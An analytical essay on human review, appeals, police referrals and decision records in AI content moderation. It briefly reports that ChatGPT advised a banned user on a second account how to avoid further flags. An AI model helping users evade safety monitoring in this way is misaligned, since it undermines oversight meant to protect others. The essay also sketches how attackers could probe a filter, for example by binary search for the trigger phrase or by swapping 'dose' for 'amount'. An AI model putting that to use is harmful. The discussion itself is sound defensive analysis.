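Suppose a service flags 10,000 messages. Of these, 2,000 score close to the threshold, and 40% of those are harmless. The other 8,000 score high, and 5% of those are harmless. Reviewers who see only the messages near the threshold could correct up to 800 errors but would miss the other 400. The people who sent those 400 may also be the worst off, if the company reserves its heaviest automatic penalties for high scores.

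A second model can expose some confident mistakes. If one classifier scores the CV at 0.95 and another scores it at 0.1, at least one of them is probably badly wrong. Many disagreements don't need a reviewer, though. When Anthropic's stronger classifier clears an exchange that its small probe flagged, the company has good reason to rely on the stronger one. Disagreement is a better trigger when neither model is clearly superior, but even then the two may have learned different definitions. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that some messages labelled as hate speech in one research dataset wouldn't meet the definitions behind others.

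### Faults in the rule or the system

A classifier assigns a score even to items its designers never thought about, so the score may not show a gap in the policy. Better signs of a gap are when competent reviewers reach opposite answers, as they did about the Pakistani politician's speech, or when applying the rule correctly gives an absurd result. Another sign is wrong flags that continue after a developer has tried every setting, which Microsoft says probably come from a problem in the policy definition or the model.

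When the rule itself is in question, the case should go to someone who can interpret or change it, because a reviewer who can only apply it will repeat the result. The reviewer may also need specialist knowledge. Activists and journalists in the Middle East complained that Facebook's algorithms had mistaken their content for the promotion of terrorism. The company acknowledged that a moderator with "regional and language expertise" had to review those decisions, according to Kiritchenko and colleagues.

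A surge of appeals about the same rule should trigger human review, because it can reveal faults that aren't visible in a single appeal. In autumn 2020, Facebook's software removed seemingly innocuous advertisements by small businesses, which lost revenue and didn't know how to prevent further removals. One such complaint could come from a merchant who had misread the advertising rules, but several hundred in a week about the same rule suggest that the system is at fault. A reviewer can examine 20 of them closely and, if they share a cause, have the company correct the whole group. The company should investigate a surge rather than automatically reverse the decisions, because organised spammers could file 500 identical appeals.

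A random sample of decisions for human review should include ones that no user has contested and no software has marked as doubtful. Reviewing 200 out of 100,000 blocks will directly help very few of the people affected, but it gives the company an estimate of how often its blocks are wrong, which it needs to ration reviewers' time sensibly.

### A rule for scarce reviewers

Whether a case deserves a reviewer's time depends on six quantities:

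- *p*, the chance that the decision is wrong
- *r*, the chance that review corrects a wrong decision
- *W*, the cost of leaving the error uncorrected
- *s*, the chance that review wrongly frees a real violation
- *H*, the harm that the freed violation would do
- *c*, the cost of the review

If the decision is wrong, review saves *W* with probability *r*, so the expected gain is *p* × *r* × *W*. If the decision is right, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, review may free a real violation, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *s* × *H*. The company pays *c* either way. Review is therefore worthwhile when

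*p* × *r* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *H* > *c*.

Solving for *p* gives the cut-off:

*p* > (*c* + *s* × *H*) ÷ (*r* × *W* + *s* × *H*).

Suppose that *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.05 and *c* = 2, with all costs in the same unit.

| Decision | *W* | *H* | Calculation | Review if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked message | 20 | 40 | (2 + 2) ÷ (16 + 2) | 0.22 |
| Ban | 2,000 | 40 | (2 + 2) ÷ (1,600 + 2) | 0.0025 |
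| Ban on a potentially dangerous user | 2,000 | 4,000 | (2 + 200) ÷ (1,600 + 200) | 0.11 |

These values are illustrative, but the gap between the cut-offs for a message and an ordinary ban would remain even if the values changed a lot. A ban deserves review even if the company expects to be wrong only once in 400 cases. If reviewing the ban cost 30 instead of 2, the cut-off would still be only 0.02. A high score is therefore not a good reason to skip reviewing a ban. In the 10,000-flag example, 5% of the high-scoring decisions were wrong, which is 20 times the cut-off for an ordinary ban.

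The company can justify reviewing more of the most dangerous accounts by making the review more careful, although the last row seems to imply that these accounts should get less review. If two reviewers must agree before restoring an account, and their errors are independent, *s* falls to 0.0025 and *r* to 0.64, while *c* rises to 4. The cut-off drops to about 0.011, a tenth of its previous value. Careless review raises the cut-off. If reviewers corrected only one error in five, a blocked message would need a *p* above 0.67 to qualify for review.

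#### Estimating the chance of error

Companies have to estimate *p* from audits, separately for different rules, languages and penalties, because a classifier's score doesn't estimate it. A score of 0.93, for example, doesn't mean that the decision has a 7% chance of being wrong. In the hypothetical service that handled 100 million messages, 69% of flags were wrong with one classifier and about 10% with two. An average block would therefore easily exceed the 0.22 threshold for human review with one classifier, but would need some further sign of error with two.

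An appeal also changes the estimate. If the Reddit moderators' 11% were a fair guide to how often appellants are right, which is doubtful for a different service, an appeal alone would justify human review of an ordinary ban but not of a blocked message. Review of a blocked message might be justified if the user also supplied a convincing new fact.

If more cases pass the test than the staff can handle, the company should compare their expected benefit per minute of review. A ban that has a 2% chance of being wrong and needs 30 minutes of review has an expected benefit of about 30 before costs, or 1 per minute. A blocked message that has a 60% chance of having been blocked wrongly and takes two minutes has an expected benefit of 8.8, or 4.4 per minute, so it should go first. If the ban had a 10% chance of being wrong, its benefit would be about 5.3 per minute and it would go ahead of the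 message.

Someone has to choose *W*, and a company has an interest in setting it low. It might count the lost subscription but not lost earnings. One could also object to the calculation itself, because someone who faces a permanent ban arguably deserves a hearing whether or not the expected benefit exceeds the cost. For ordinary bans, the two views lead to nearly the same policy because the cut-off is so low. They differ when the company thinks the user is dangerous, which is also when a false accusation does the most damage.

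### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system both to decide cases and to choose which ones to hand to a person. In the usual version, each handover carries a fixed penalty and the person answers immediately. The rule above makes similar assumptions. Lykouris and Weng drop them because reviewers work through a queue, and every case added to it can delay the rest. They cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when the platform had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

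Delay grows much faster than the workload. Suppose a team can review 100 appeals an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, the average time from filing to answer is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) hours. That average rises from six minutes at 90 appeals an hour to an hour at 99. At 101, the backlog grows without limit.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, software can identify a post's type but not how harmful that particular post is. It first decides whether to keep the post up and whether to send it for review. Later, it selects which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

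The software decides whether posts need human review by estimating the average loss from relying on its own best guess. For example, half the posts containing a type of mild insult might do a little harm, scored as 0.3, and half a little good, scored as −0.1. The average is 0.1, so the software removes them all, at an average loss of 0.05 per post. Another type of post might contain a phrase that is a joke four times in five, scoring −4, and a real threat the fifth time, scoring 6. The average is −2, so the software keeps them all, at an average loss of 1.2 per post. A reviewer would do 24 times as much good by checking the second type, even though the insults are much closer to the border between keeping and removing.

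The software then multiplies the expected loss by how long people will view the post. It sends the post for review if the weighted result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Moderately doubtful posts therefore get a reviewer when the queue is short, but a longer queue limits review to posts with more at stake.

Lykouris and Weng compare these policies with an idealised one that has the same staff. If a platform relies on software alone or on people alone, the average extra loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under their rule, the bound on this loss grows only with the square root of that time, so it rises tenfold if posts stay in view 100 times as long. In simulations, their rule also outperformed rules that ignored the queue. They assume that reviewers always recognise harm, but research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt that.

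#### What queues change for appeals

The same reasoning applies to the rule for scarce reviewers, where *c* should include the delay that each case imposes on the others. With the earlier values, reviewing a blocked message with a *p* of 0.4 has an expected benefit of 5.2. That justifies review on a quiet day, when *c* is 2, but not on a busy day, when delay raises *c* to 7. Reviewing a ban with a *p* of 0.05 has an expected benefit of 78, which justifies review on both days.

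*W* can also shrink while the user waits. Reviewing the venom question a week later does little for a student who has already handed in her essay.

If the cut-off for human review rises with the number of appeals waiting, someone who appeals during a rush may be denied the human reviewer that a similar case would get at a quieter time. That may be tolerable for blocked messages, but it is unfair for permanent bans, and Article 20 makes no exception for busy periods. A rush of appeals may also come from a fault in the system, as could have happened when OpenAI suspended accounts by mistake in June 2026. Raising the cut-off then would reduce human review just when errors were most common. The company should check for a cluster of similar appeals before it raises the cut-off.

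Deferral also affects what the system learns. Reviewers' answers become training data, so software that sends people only the cases it scores as uncertain gets few corrections to mistakes it made with high confidence. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. They propose sending some posts to reviewers mainly because the answers would improve later decisions. Reviewers see these posts first, but the system keeps no more than one of them waiting at a time, so that they don't take up too much of the reviewers' time. The software picks types of posts it has too little data on, so these reviews don't replace a random sample.

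More accurate flagging can shorten the review queue without any change in scheduling. The Indian Express reports that in early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images flagged 48% fewer images than before while finding the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers could therefore find as many abusive images by checking about half as many flagged ones.

### Review for other people's safety

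A company may also send a conversation to a human reviewer because someone else could be in danger. The reviewer judges whether the user may hurt somebody, not whether a ban was a mistake. A spammer's ban, for example, can be correct even if nobody is at risk. Users usually don't know about a safety review, so they can't request one or supply new context. The company has to rely on flags, reports from other people and its staff's judgment.

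OpenAI says its software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff then decide whether to dismiss the flag, act on a violation or escalate the case. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans for violence involve only OpenAI and the user, who can appeal. OpenAI says it reviews those appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is poor wording because an appeal is supposed to be able to change the outcome.

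#### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the attacker's account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to them.

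The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated what to do, with some urging managers to alert the police. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* attributes this account to anonymous sources of the Wall Street Journal. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the first account for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall, and that ChatGPT had advised the user, on her second account, how to avoid further flags. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarises that report and adds that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on it.

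If these accounts are right, the trigger for human review worked, because the software flagged the conversations and people read them. The dispute is over the company's later decision that the conversations fell short of its threshold for telling the police. Sending more cases to reviewers wouldn't have changed that decision. The ban also offered limited protection, because the person could open another account.

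#### The referral rules that followed

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's earlier policy let staff report a user to the police if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to find a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

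OpenAI made that last statement after the attack, when it knew which account had mattered. The statement doesn't show how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, or how many of those belong to people who would never hurt anyone. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria are better at identifying dangerous users or just flag more accounts.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems for detecting violence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. His office said that by September OpenAI was in direct contact with the federal police's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past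 cases, but that it was too early to call the measures sufficient.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. It would be most useful to know how many cases reviewers considered and rejected, and what the police concluded about the ones they received.

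Courts and legislators may eventually set the threshold. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The claims remain untested, and no court has yet held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Federal Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols for violence and self-harm. It was still before Parliament in late September (CityNews, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

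In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) asks who sets the threshold for reporting a conversation, who checks it and what happens to a warning that falls just below it. He opposes a duty to report every disturbing conversation because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he argues that the public can't tell whether the system works if nobody can examine a private threshold. To examine OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

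#### When a referral is wrong

Planned attacks are so rare that even a very careful process can refer mostly innocent people. Suppose 500 million people use an assistant, and 100 of them discuss an attack they are planning. If the company identifies 80 of the 100 but misjudges one in 100,000 of the other users, it will refer about 5,000 people who planned nothing. OpenAI's total of just over 200 in a quarter suggests a much stricter process, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 were dangerous.

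Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous than referrals about planned violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Many such reports concern an existing image, which a reviewer can compare with a definition. A referral about planned violence depends on predicting what a person will do, so a company can't safely use the same procedure for it as for images.

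A Brazilian case shows how seriously a referral can affect the person concerned. OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The danger to a child may have justified the referral even on uncertain evidence. But if the lawyer is right about the messages, investigators lacked replies they might have needed to distinguish a plan from a story that the user and the chatbot were inventing together.

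Too many referrals can also hide the important ones. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* covers a YouTube executive's evidence to the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport attack, in which a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in England. He said that reporting all the hate speech YouTube removes would leave the authorities "inundated". YouTube has an interest in avoiding a duty to report, but the objection is sound for hate speech in general, though much weaker for a specific threat against a named person.

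The Southport attacker had come to the authorities' attention many times, including through three referrals to Prevent, the UK's counter-extremism programme. Officials assessed each referral separately instead of considering them together as evidence of a growing risk, according to the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026). An AI company could make the same mistake by judging every flagged conversation in isolation, or the opposite mistake by adding up flags that earlier reviewers had dismissed as fiction. A reviewer should therefore see the earlier flags and what her colleagues concluded about them.

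When a company refers a conversation to the police, the user usually can't contest the decision beforehand, because a warning might give a real attacker time to act. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's conclusion could partly make up for that. In urgent cases, the second review could happen right after the referral, and the company could tell the user once the police confirm that it's safe.

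The company should also separate safety reviews from appeals as far as it can. If users think that every appeal invites a search for reasons to call the police, people with harmless but embarrassing conversations won't appeal. A reviewer who finds a credible threat during an appeal can't ignore it, but she can pass it to the safety staff and continue to judge the ban on its merits. If the appeal shows that a conversation referred to the police was fiction, the company should restore the account and tell the police, who may still be acting on the referral.

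## What the notice and the appeal record should contain

A reviewer can check only what the company has kept. Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol in a day would damage the liver of a patient who weighs 42 kilograms. The patient has been taking a cold remedy on top of her prescribed tablets, and the nurse wants to know whether to call a doctor. A self-harm classifier blocks the answer. The large AI companies don't let users appeal against a single block, but suppose this one does, and the nurse appeals two days later. By then the company may have changed its rule, its classifier or both, so the reviewer needs a record of which versions were in use at the time of the block.

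### Four documents

| Document | Who reads it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The user | What happened, why, and how can I contest it? |
| Internal log | The company's engineers and investigators | What did each part of the system do? |
| Appeal record | The user, the reviewer and anyone who examines the case later | How did the company reach this decision, and how did it answer the user's objection? |
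| Transparency report | The public, regulators and researchers | How does the company treat its users as a whole? |

None of these documents can replace the others. The company sends the notice before the nurse objects, so it can't contain her argument or the reply. The log may hold hundreds of technical entries about one message, some of which would help an attacker. A transparency report would count her block among thousands of others.

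The appeal record takes a few entries from the log and adds the appeal and its outcome. The company has to copy those entries before it deletes the log. A platform that deletes its logs after 30 days could receive a valid DSA complaint months later about a decision it can no longer reconstruct.

### The statement of reasons

Article 17 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires hosting services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions imposed because the service considers the user's information illegal or against its terms. Hosting services include the online platforms that must handle complaints under Article 20, but also services that store information without spreading it to the public. A private file-storage service that deletes a document may therefore have to give the document's owner reasons without having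 to run a DSA complaint system.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarises what the statement must contain:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- the facts and circumstances behind it
- any use of automated means
- the law or contract term that applies, and why the content falls under it
- clear information about how to seek redress

The nurse's block probably falls outside Article 17 for the same reason that an ordinary refusal fits Article 20 badly, but the list is still a good template for a notice:

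> At 9.42 today our software stopped an answer about paracetamol because it classed your question as a request for a harmful dose (self-harm rule, section 3, version 7). No person has read the question. The block affects this answer only and doesn't count against your account. If you think we made a mistake, you can explain why here, and a person will review it.

Software could fill in this notice from stored data without composing an explanation. The notice is incomplete, but the nurse can learn from it that the dose caused the problem and that she should explain why she asked.

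The law leaves a lot of room for vaguer notices. Article 17 requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but no benchmark or guidance defines that standard (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*), so the companies that write the notices decide how specific to be.

### The public database

Online platforms must also submit their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs so that outsiders can follow moderation decisions almost in real time. It listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026, according to Brandes. It has an entry for each decision, unlike an ordinary transparency report. The entries leave out the moderated content and all personal data, so readers can see what a platform says it did but can't judge whether the decision was right.

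Under the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform must state the kind of restriction, the type of content, and a category such as "scams and/or fraud", and say whether it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It must also describe the facts in up to 5,000 characters and explain, in up to 2,000, why the content breaks the law or the platform's terms. More specific keywords are optional.

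The database records automated detection and automated decisions separately. The detection field takes a yes or no, while the decision field records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In the Commission's sample entry, a trusted flagger (an expert organisation whose reports get priority) found the content, and software then took part in the decision. In the nurse's case, both the detection and the decision would be automated. A single "automation used" field would not distinguish the two cases.

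The term "partially automated" covers decisions where a moderator reads the whole conversation as well as those where a moderator clicks "confirm" after three seconds. The database also has no field for the software version or the result of an appeal.

#### What platforms report

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the transparency reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. It analysed about 630 million statements and found problems at all eight.

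Some statements arrived late. Platforms must submit them "without undue delay". LinkedIn usually did so on the day of the decision, but X's median delay was about 31 days, and it submitted nothing on 52 days.

The automation fields were even less reliable. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any decision in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described this mismatch at both platforms. This matters for appeals because a user whose decision is wrongly marked "partially automated" in the statement might conclude that she has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

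The totals also differed. Excluding advertisements, YouTube's report listed about 30 million removals and other actions that the company took on its own initiative under its terms, while the database had about 170,000. Facebook's two figures, 172 million and 184 million, were much closer. YouTube's gap may come from different counting methods and doesn't prove that the company hid anything, but outsiders can't tell which figure to use.

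Brandes examined the wording of one statement from each of 25 platforms. Every statement identified who had decided and what restriction applied. Only seven explained what about the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading only one did. It explained that a browser extension was removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. Another platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. The European Commission constantly runs consistency checks on the database, according to its *General FAQ*, but a check for blank fields would accept that entry.

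The sample is very small and mostly from a single day, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. It can't show how common good explanations are across billions of entries. It also includes only the public versions of the statements, which have no field for how to appeal, so the users may have received fuller ones.

The design of the database may encourage vagueness. Ranucci and colleagues cite an earlier study's estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. Platforms must then choose from 17 overlapping categories. A banned nude image, for example, could go under a specific category or under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has its own keyword for nudity. The second option is always accurate, because anything the terms prohibit violates them. Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding a compulsory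 field for the kind of rule, such as a rule about harm or about who may hold an account. An appeal record can go further and cite the exact clause.

### A record for the nurse's appeal

Brandes argues that a good decision record lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. To test whether a record needs a piece of information, he removes it and asks which of those four things the reader can no longer do. The table applies a similar test to an invented record of the nurse's appeal.

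| Field | Entry | What the appeal loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | B-118204 | The reviewer may open the wrong case, and the nurse can't prove which decision a reply concerns |
| Time | Blocked 12 October, 09:42; appealed 14 October, 18:05; decided 15 October, 11:20 | Nobody can tell which rule was in force or how long the review took |
| Action | Answer stopped before display; one flag added to the account's internal history | The company may release the answer but leave the flag |
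| Rule and version | Self-harm rule, section 3, version 7 | The nurse can't argue that an exception covers her question |
| Model and classifier | Assistant 5.2; self-harm classifier 3.1; threshold setting 12 | The company can't repeat the decision or find other users with the same problem |
| Human involvement | Detection and decision by software; appeal decided by a trained reviewer, staff code 27 | The nurse can't tell whether a person has considered her case |
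| Material relied on | Her question and two earlier messages; no files or stored memory | The reviewer may judge the question out of context |
| User's statement | "I'm a ward nurse. My patient took a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol." | The reviewer knows only what the classifier knew |
| Reviewer's reasons | Section 3 permits questions about safe limits in patient care. The earlier messages discuss the patient's treatment and support the nurse's explanation | The nurse can't tell whether anyone considered her argument, or what to dispute if she loses |
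| Outcome | Overturned | The nurse can't show that the company accepted its mistake, and the company can't count it |
| Remedy | Answer provided and flag deleted on 15 October; case sent to the classifier team | Nobody can check that the company carried out the correction |

According to the notice, the block didn't count against the nurse's account, but the record shows a flag in the account's internal history. A reviewer who compares the two documents can see the contradiction and have it corrected. Neither the reviewer nor the nurse would have known about the flag from the notice alone.

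The company should fill in everything up to "material relied on" when it makes the decision, then add later events without overwriting the earlier entries. Otherwise an employee could change the original reason to fit the reply to the appeal. One of Brandes' automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. A false date would defeat that check, so outsiders need other ways to verify a record.

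What an appeal's outcome means can depend on which version of the rule was in force. Suppose version 7 prohibited all questions about harmful doses, and the company added the exception for patient care on 13 October, the day after the block. The nurse should get her answer either way, but the record should then say that the company changed its rule, because the classifier had applied the old one correctly. If the company recorded a false positive, its engineers might waste time looking for a fault in the classifier.

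Outsiders can look up some old rules for the largest platforms because the Commission keeps dated versions of their terms in a separate database. Ranucci and colleagues retrieved 480 documents from it in July 2026. However, a classifier may use internal instructions that are more detailed than the published terms. The record should identify those instructions too, even if the user can't read all of them.

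"Material relied on" has to include any text the classifier read that the user did not type. If the nurse had uploaded a ward handbook with a chapter on suicide, the handbook might have caused the block. Unless the record showed that the classifier had read the file, she could keep rewriting her question without success.

### Reasons written after the decision

Instead of using a fixed notice, the company could ask a language model to explain the block, but the model would have no access to the classifier's calculation. Given the nurse's question, the rule and the fact that the classifier had stopped the answer, the model might offer the plausible explanation that she had asked about a harmful dose without giving a clinical reason. But the classifier may have reacted to the word "damage", to the patient's low weight or to an earlier message. If the company told the same model that the classifier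 had allowed the question, the model could probably justify that result just as fluently.

An explanation generated by the same model that issued the refusal is slightly more credible, since one system produced both. But it is still generated text and may not describe what led to the refusal.

Three pieces of recent research show how a convincing reason can differ from the real basis of a decision, although none tests moderation notices directly:

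- Trujillo and colleagues cite work in which language models matched platforms' vague statements to clauses in their terms. The models found likely clauses without knowing how the platform had actually decided, so a good match doesn't show that the platform applied that clause.
- Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from platforms' terms into categories and support every choice with a quotation and a short explanation. In a test on 75 passages, a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the categories it assigned. The reader was one of the researchers and had no legal training, so some of the errors may have been hers. Still, the model supplied a reason for the choices she rejected as well as for those she accepted.
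- The language model that graded statements for Brandes initially reported a stricter standard as if it were the study's rule. A second model's review led to a correction. The study had a written protocol from before the grading began, so there was something to compare the reported rule with.

Courts have long had the same difficulty with human officials. As Brandes explains, US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, because judges suspect new reasons are rationalisations. This rule doesn't bind private AI companies, but it would be sensible for them to adopt it.

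For example, the reviewer might decide that the nurse's question didn't break the self-harm rule but did break a separate rule against individual medical advice. The reviewer should then overturn the original decision and issue a new one that cites the medical rule and that the nurse can contest. The company shouldn't swap one reason for the other and record the block as upheld, because the nurse has argued only about self-harm.

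#### Repeating the decision

If the company has kept the exact input, the classifier's version and its settings, it can investigate the cause of a block without asking a model for an explanation. Engineers can rerun the old classifier on the same input, check that it blocks the answer again, and then change one thing at a time. If the block disappears when they remove the ward handbook but stays when they remove the word "damage", they have good evidence that the block depended on the handbook.

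This is harder for a refusal by the main model, which may answer the same question differently each time. The company could run the question 20 times and record how often the model refused. If it refused 13 times, the record would show that the refusal the nurse received was not a rare result, though it wouldn't explain why the model refused originally.

Repeating a decision shows how the software behaves, but not whether the rule is sensible. The company must also keep old versions of the software working for at least as long as users can appeal. If it can't, it should note this in the record, because a reader might otherwise assume that someone had confirmed the decision by repeating it.

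### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations design automated decisions so that others can review both the individual decision and the process behind it. They call this reviewability. They draw on English administrative law, in which courts, like those in Australia, mostly review how a public body reached its decision, such as whether an official ignored a relevant fact or considered an irrelevant one. A reviewer can check the same things in software by looking at what went into it, without understanding every calculation.

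Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, each of which should leave records:

| Stage | What to record | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the organisation wants the system and what risks it expects | Whether the company considered clinical users |
| Model building | Data, training and tests | Whether the training examples included questions from hospital staff |
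| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions and what people did | Most of her appeal record |
| Investigation | Audits, disclosures and corrections | What the classifier team did with her case |

The cause of a mistake often lies in an earlier stage. Suppose the company trained its classifier on questions from people in distress and none from nurses. The reviewer can correct the nurse's case from the appeal record alone, but that record wouldn't show the gap in the training data. To prevent the same mistake on other wards, an engineer would need to use the classifier's version number to find the training records, where the gap would be visible.

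Cobbe and colleagues stress that organisations must record what happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. A company's manual might require reviewers to read the whole conversation, but if an entry in the appeal record showed that a reviewer opened only a summary, for nine seconds, it would be much better evidence of what she did than the manual.

They also warn against recording everything. Too much information can hide the part that matters, and it creates privacy risks. The nurse's question includes health details about a patient who has never used the service and hasn't agreed to anything. The company could keep one exact copy under tight access controls and put a shortened version in the appeal record, marked to show that text is missing. Once the appeal deadline has passed, it could delete the question and keep the rule, the versions and the outcome.

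### What the company may withhold

The company should keep scores in its internal log and out of the notice. Knowing that her question scored 0.93 doesn't help the nurse, because she can't argue with the number or work out from it what to explain. But if a rewording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.90, an attacker who sees only a yes or no will think it failed, while one who sees the scores will know it helped and can keep going in the same direction.

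Detection methods are harder to withhold fairly. A company may link accounts by payment card to catch people who return after a ban, and those people would change cards if they knew. But if two flatmates share a card, one could lose their account because the other was banned. If the notice gives only "suspicious activity" as the reason, that person won't know to mention the flatmate in an appeal. The wording "We believe this account belongs to someone we have banned" would give them something to answer without revealing how the company linked the accounts.

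Complete secrecy can make an appeal pointless. Lyons and colleagues describe a dispute in Houston, where the school district used a private company's software to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company wouldn't release its code or methods, which it considered trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had too little information to challenge the decisions meaningfully. They relied on a constitutional right to due process. A chatbot user wouldn't normally have that right against a private company, but would face the same practical problem.

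Platforms usually have to keep secret who reported a user. A woman who reports threats from a former partner could be in danger if the platform named her, and the partner can dispute the meaning of his messages without knowing who complained. In a copyright dispute, though, the accused user may need to know who the claimant is to show that they don't own the picture or have given permission. The DSA allows for both cases by requiring platforms to name the person who submitted a notice only where this is strictly necessary.

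#### Do detailed reasons help people evade the rules?

The worry that attackers could use appeals to probe a filter applies even more to detailed reasons, which can help people disguise a violation if they describe how the detector works. If a notice said that the filter reacts to the word "dose", an attacker could write "amount" and ask for the same dangerous information. Explaining which rule was broken is much less risky because it mostly helps people comply. The developer of the browser extension learned that the extension requested two permissions it didn't use, and to get around that decision, the developer would have to remove them, as the rule intends.

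Pointing to the relevant passage falls somewhere in between. If one phrase in a message of 32 triggers the filter, an attacker can find it in five attempts by repeatedly testing half of the remaining phrases. Highlighting the phrase saves those five attempts, which software could make in seconds but the nurse might abandon after two. Real classifiers often react to combinations of phrases, so the search would take longer, but the honest user still gains more from the hint as long as attempts take little effort.

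A notice that identifies the flagged phrase helps an attacker more if the company limits attempts. If three flags lead to a ban, an attacker who needs five tests to find the phrase without that hint loses the account first. The stakes matter too, so a company could reasonably highlight the passage that triggered a filter for insults but name only the general rule in a case about nerve agents.

A "counterfactual" explanation tells the user what change would have led to a different result. Lyons and colleagues mention these explanations as a way to inform people without revealing a system's inner workings. For example, the company might tell the nurse that the assistant would have answered if she had mentioned that she was treating a patient. That would be very helpful to her, but anyone else could then make the same claim. The company could safely give her this explanation only if it had another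 way to check the claim, or if the answer would do little harm if misused.

A company that believes detailed notices help attackers could test this on lower-risk rules by sending detailed notices to a random half of blocked users and general ones to the rest. Reviewers would then check a sample of what each group sent next. More disguised violations after detailed notices would be evidence for withholding the details. If detailed notices mainly led to more permitted questions and better appeals, the company would have little reason to keep its notices vague.

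## Exporting the record and having it checked

If the nurse's appeal record stays on the company's servers, only people the company allows can examine it. An export is a copy of the record that the user can download, keep and show to others, such as a lawyer, a regulator or an independent dispute body.

A person should be able to read the export without special software. Programs should also be able to process it, so that an organisation with thousands of disputes can find every case involving the same rule or classifier version. The simplest way to do both is to store the record as one structured data file and generate the readable page from it, since two separately written versions could contradict each other.

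Users must also be able to get the export after a ban, when they are most likely to need it, and it must be complete enough for an outsider to judge the case. A company can test for completeness by giving an outsider a sample export and noting what they still have to ask. If the recruiter's export named the rule on cyber abuse but left out the job applicants' CVs, nobody could tell from it whether the ban was wrong. A screenshot of the ban notice would also leave out the CVs, and anyone with an image editor could alter it.

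### What an ordinary data download leaves out

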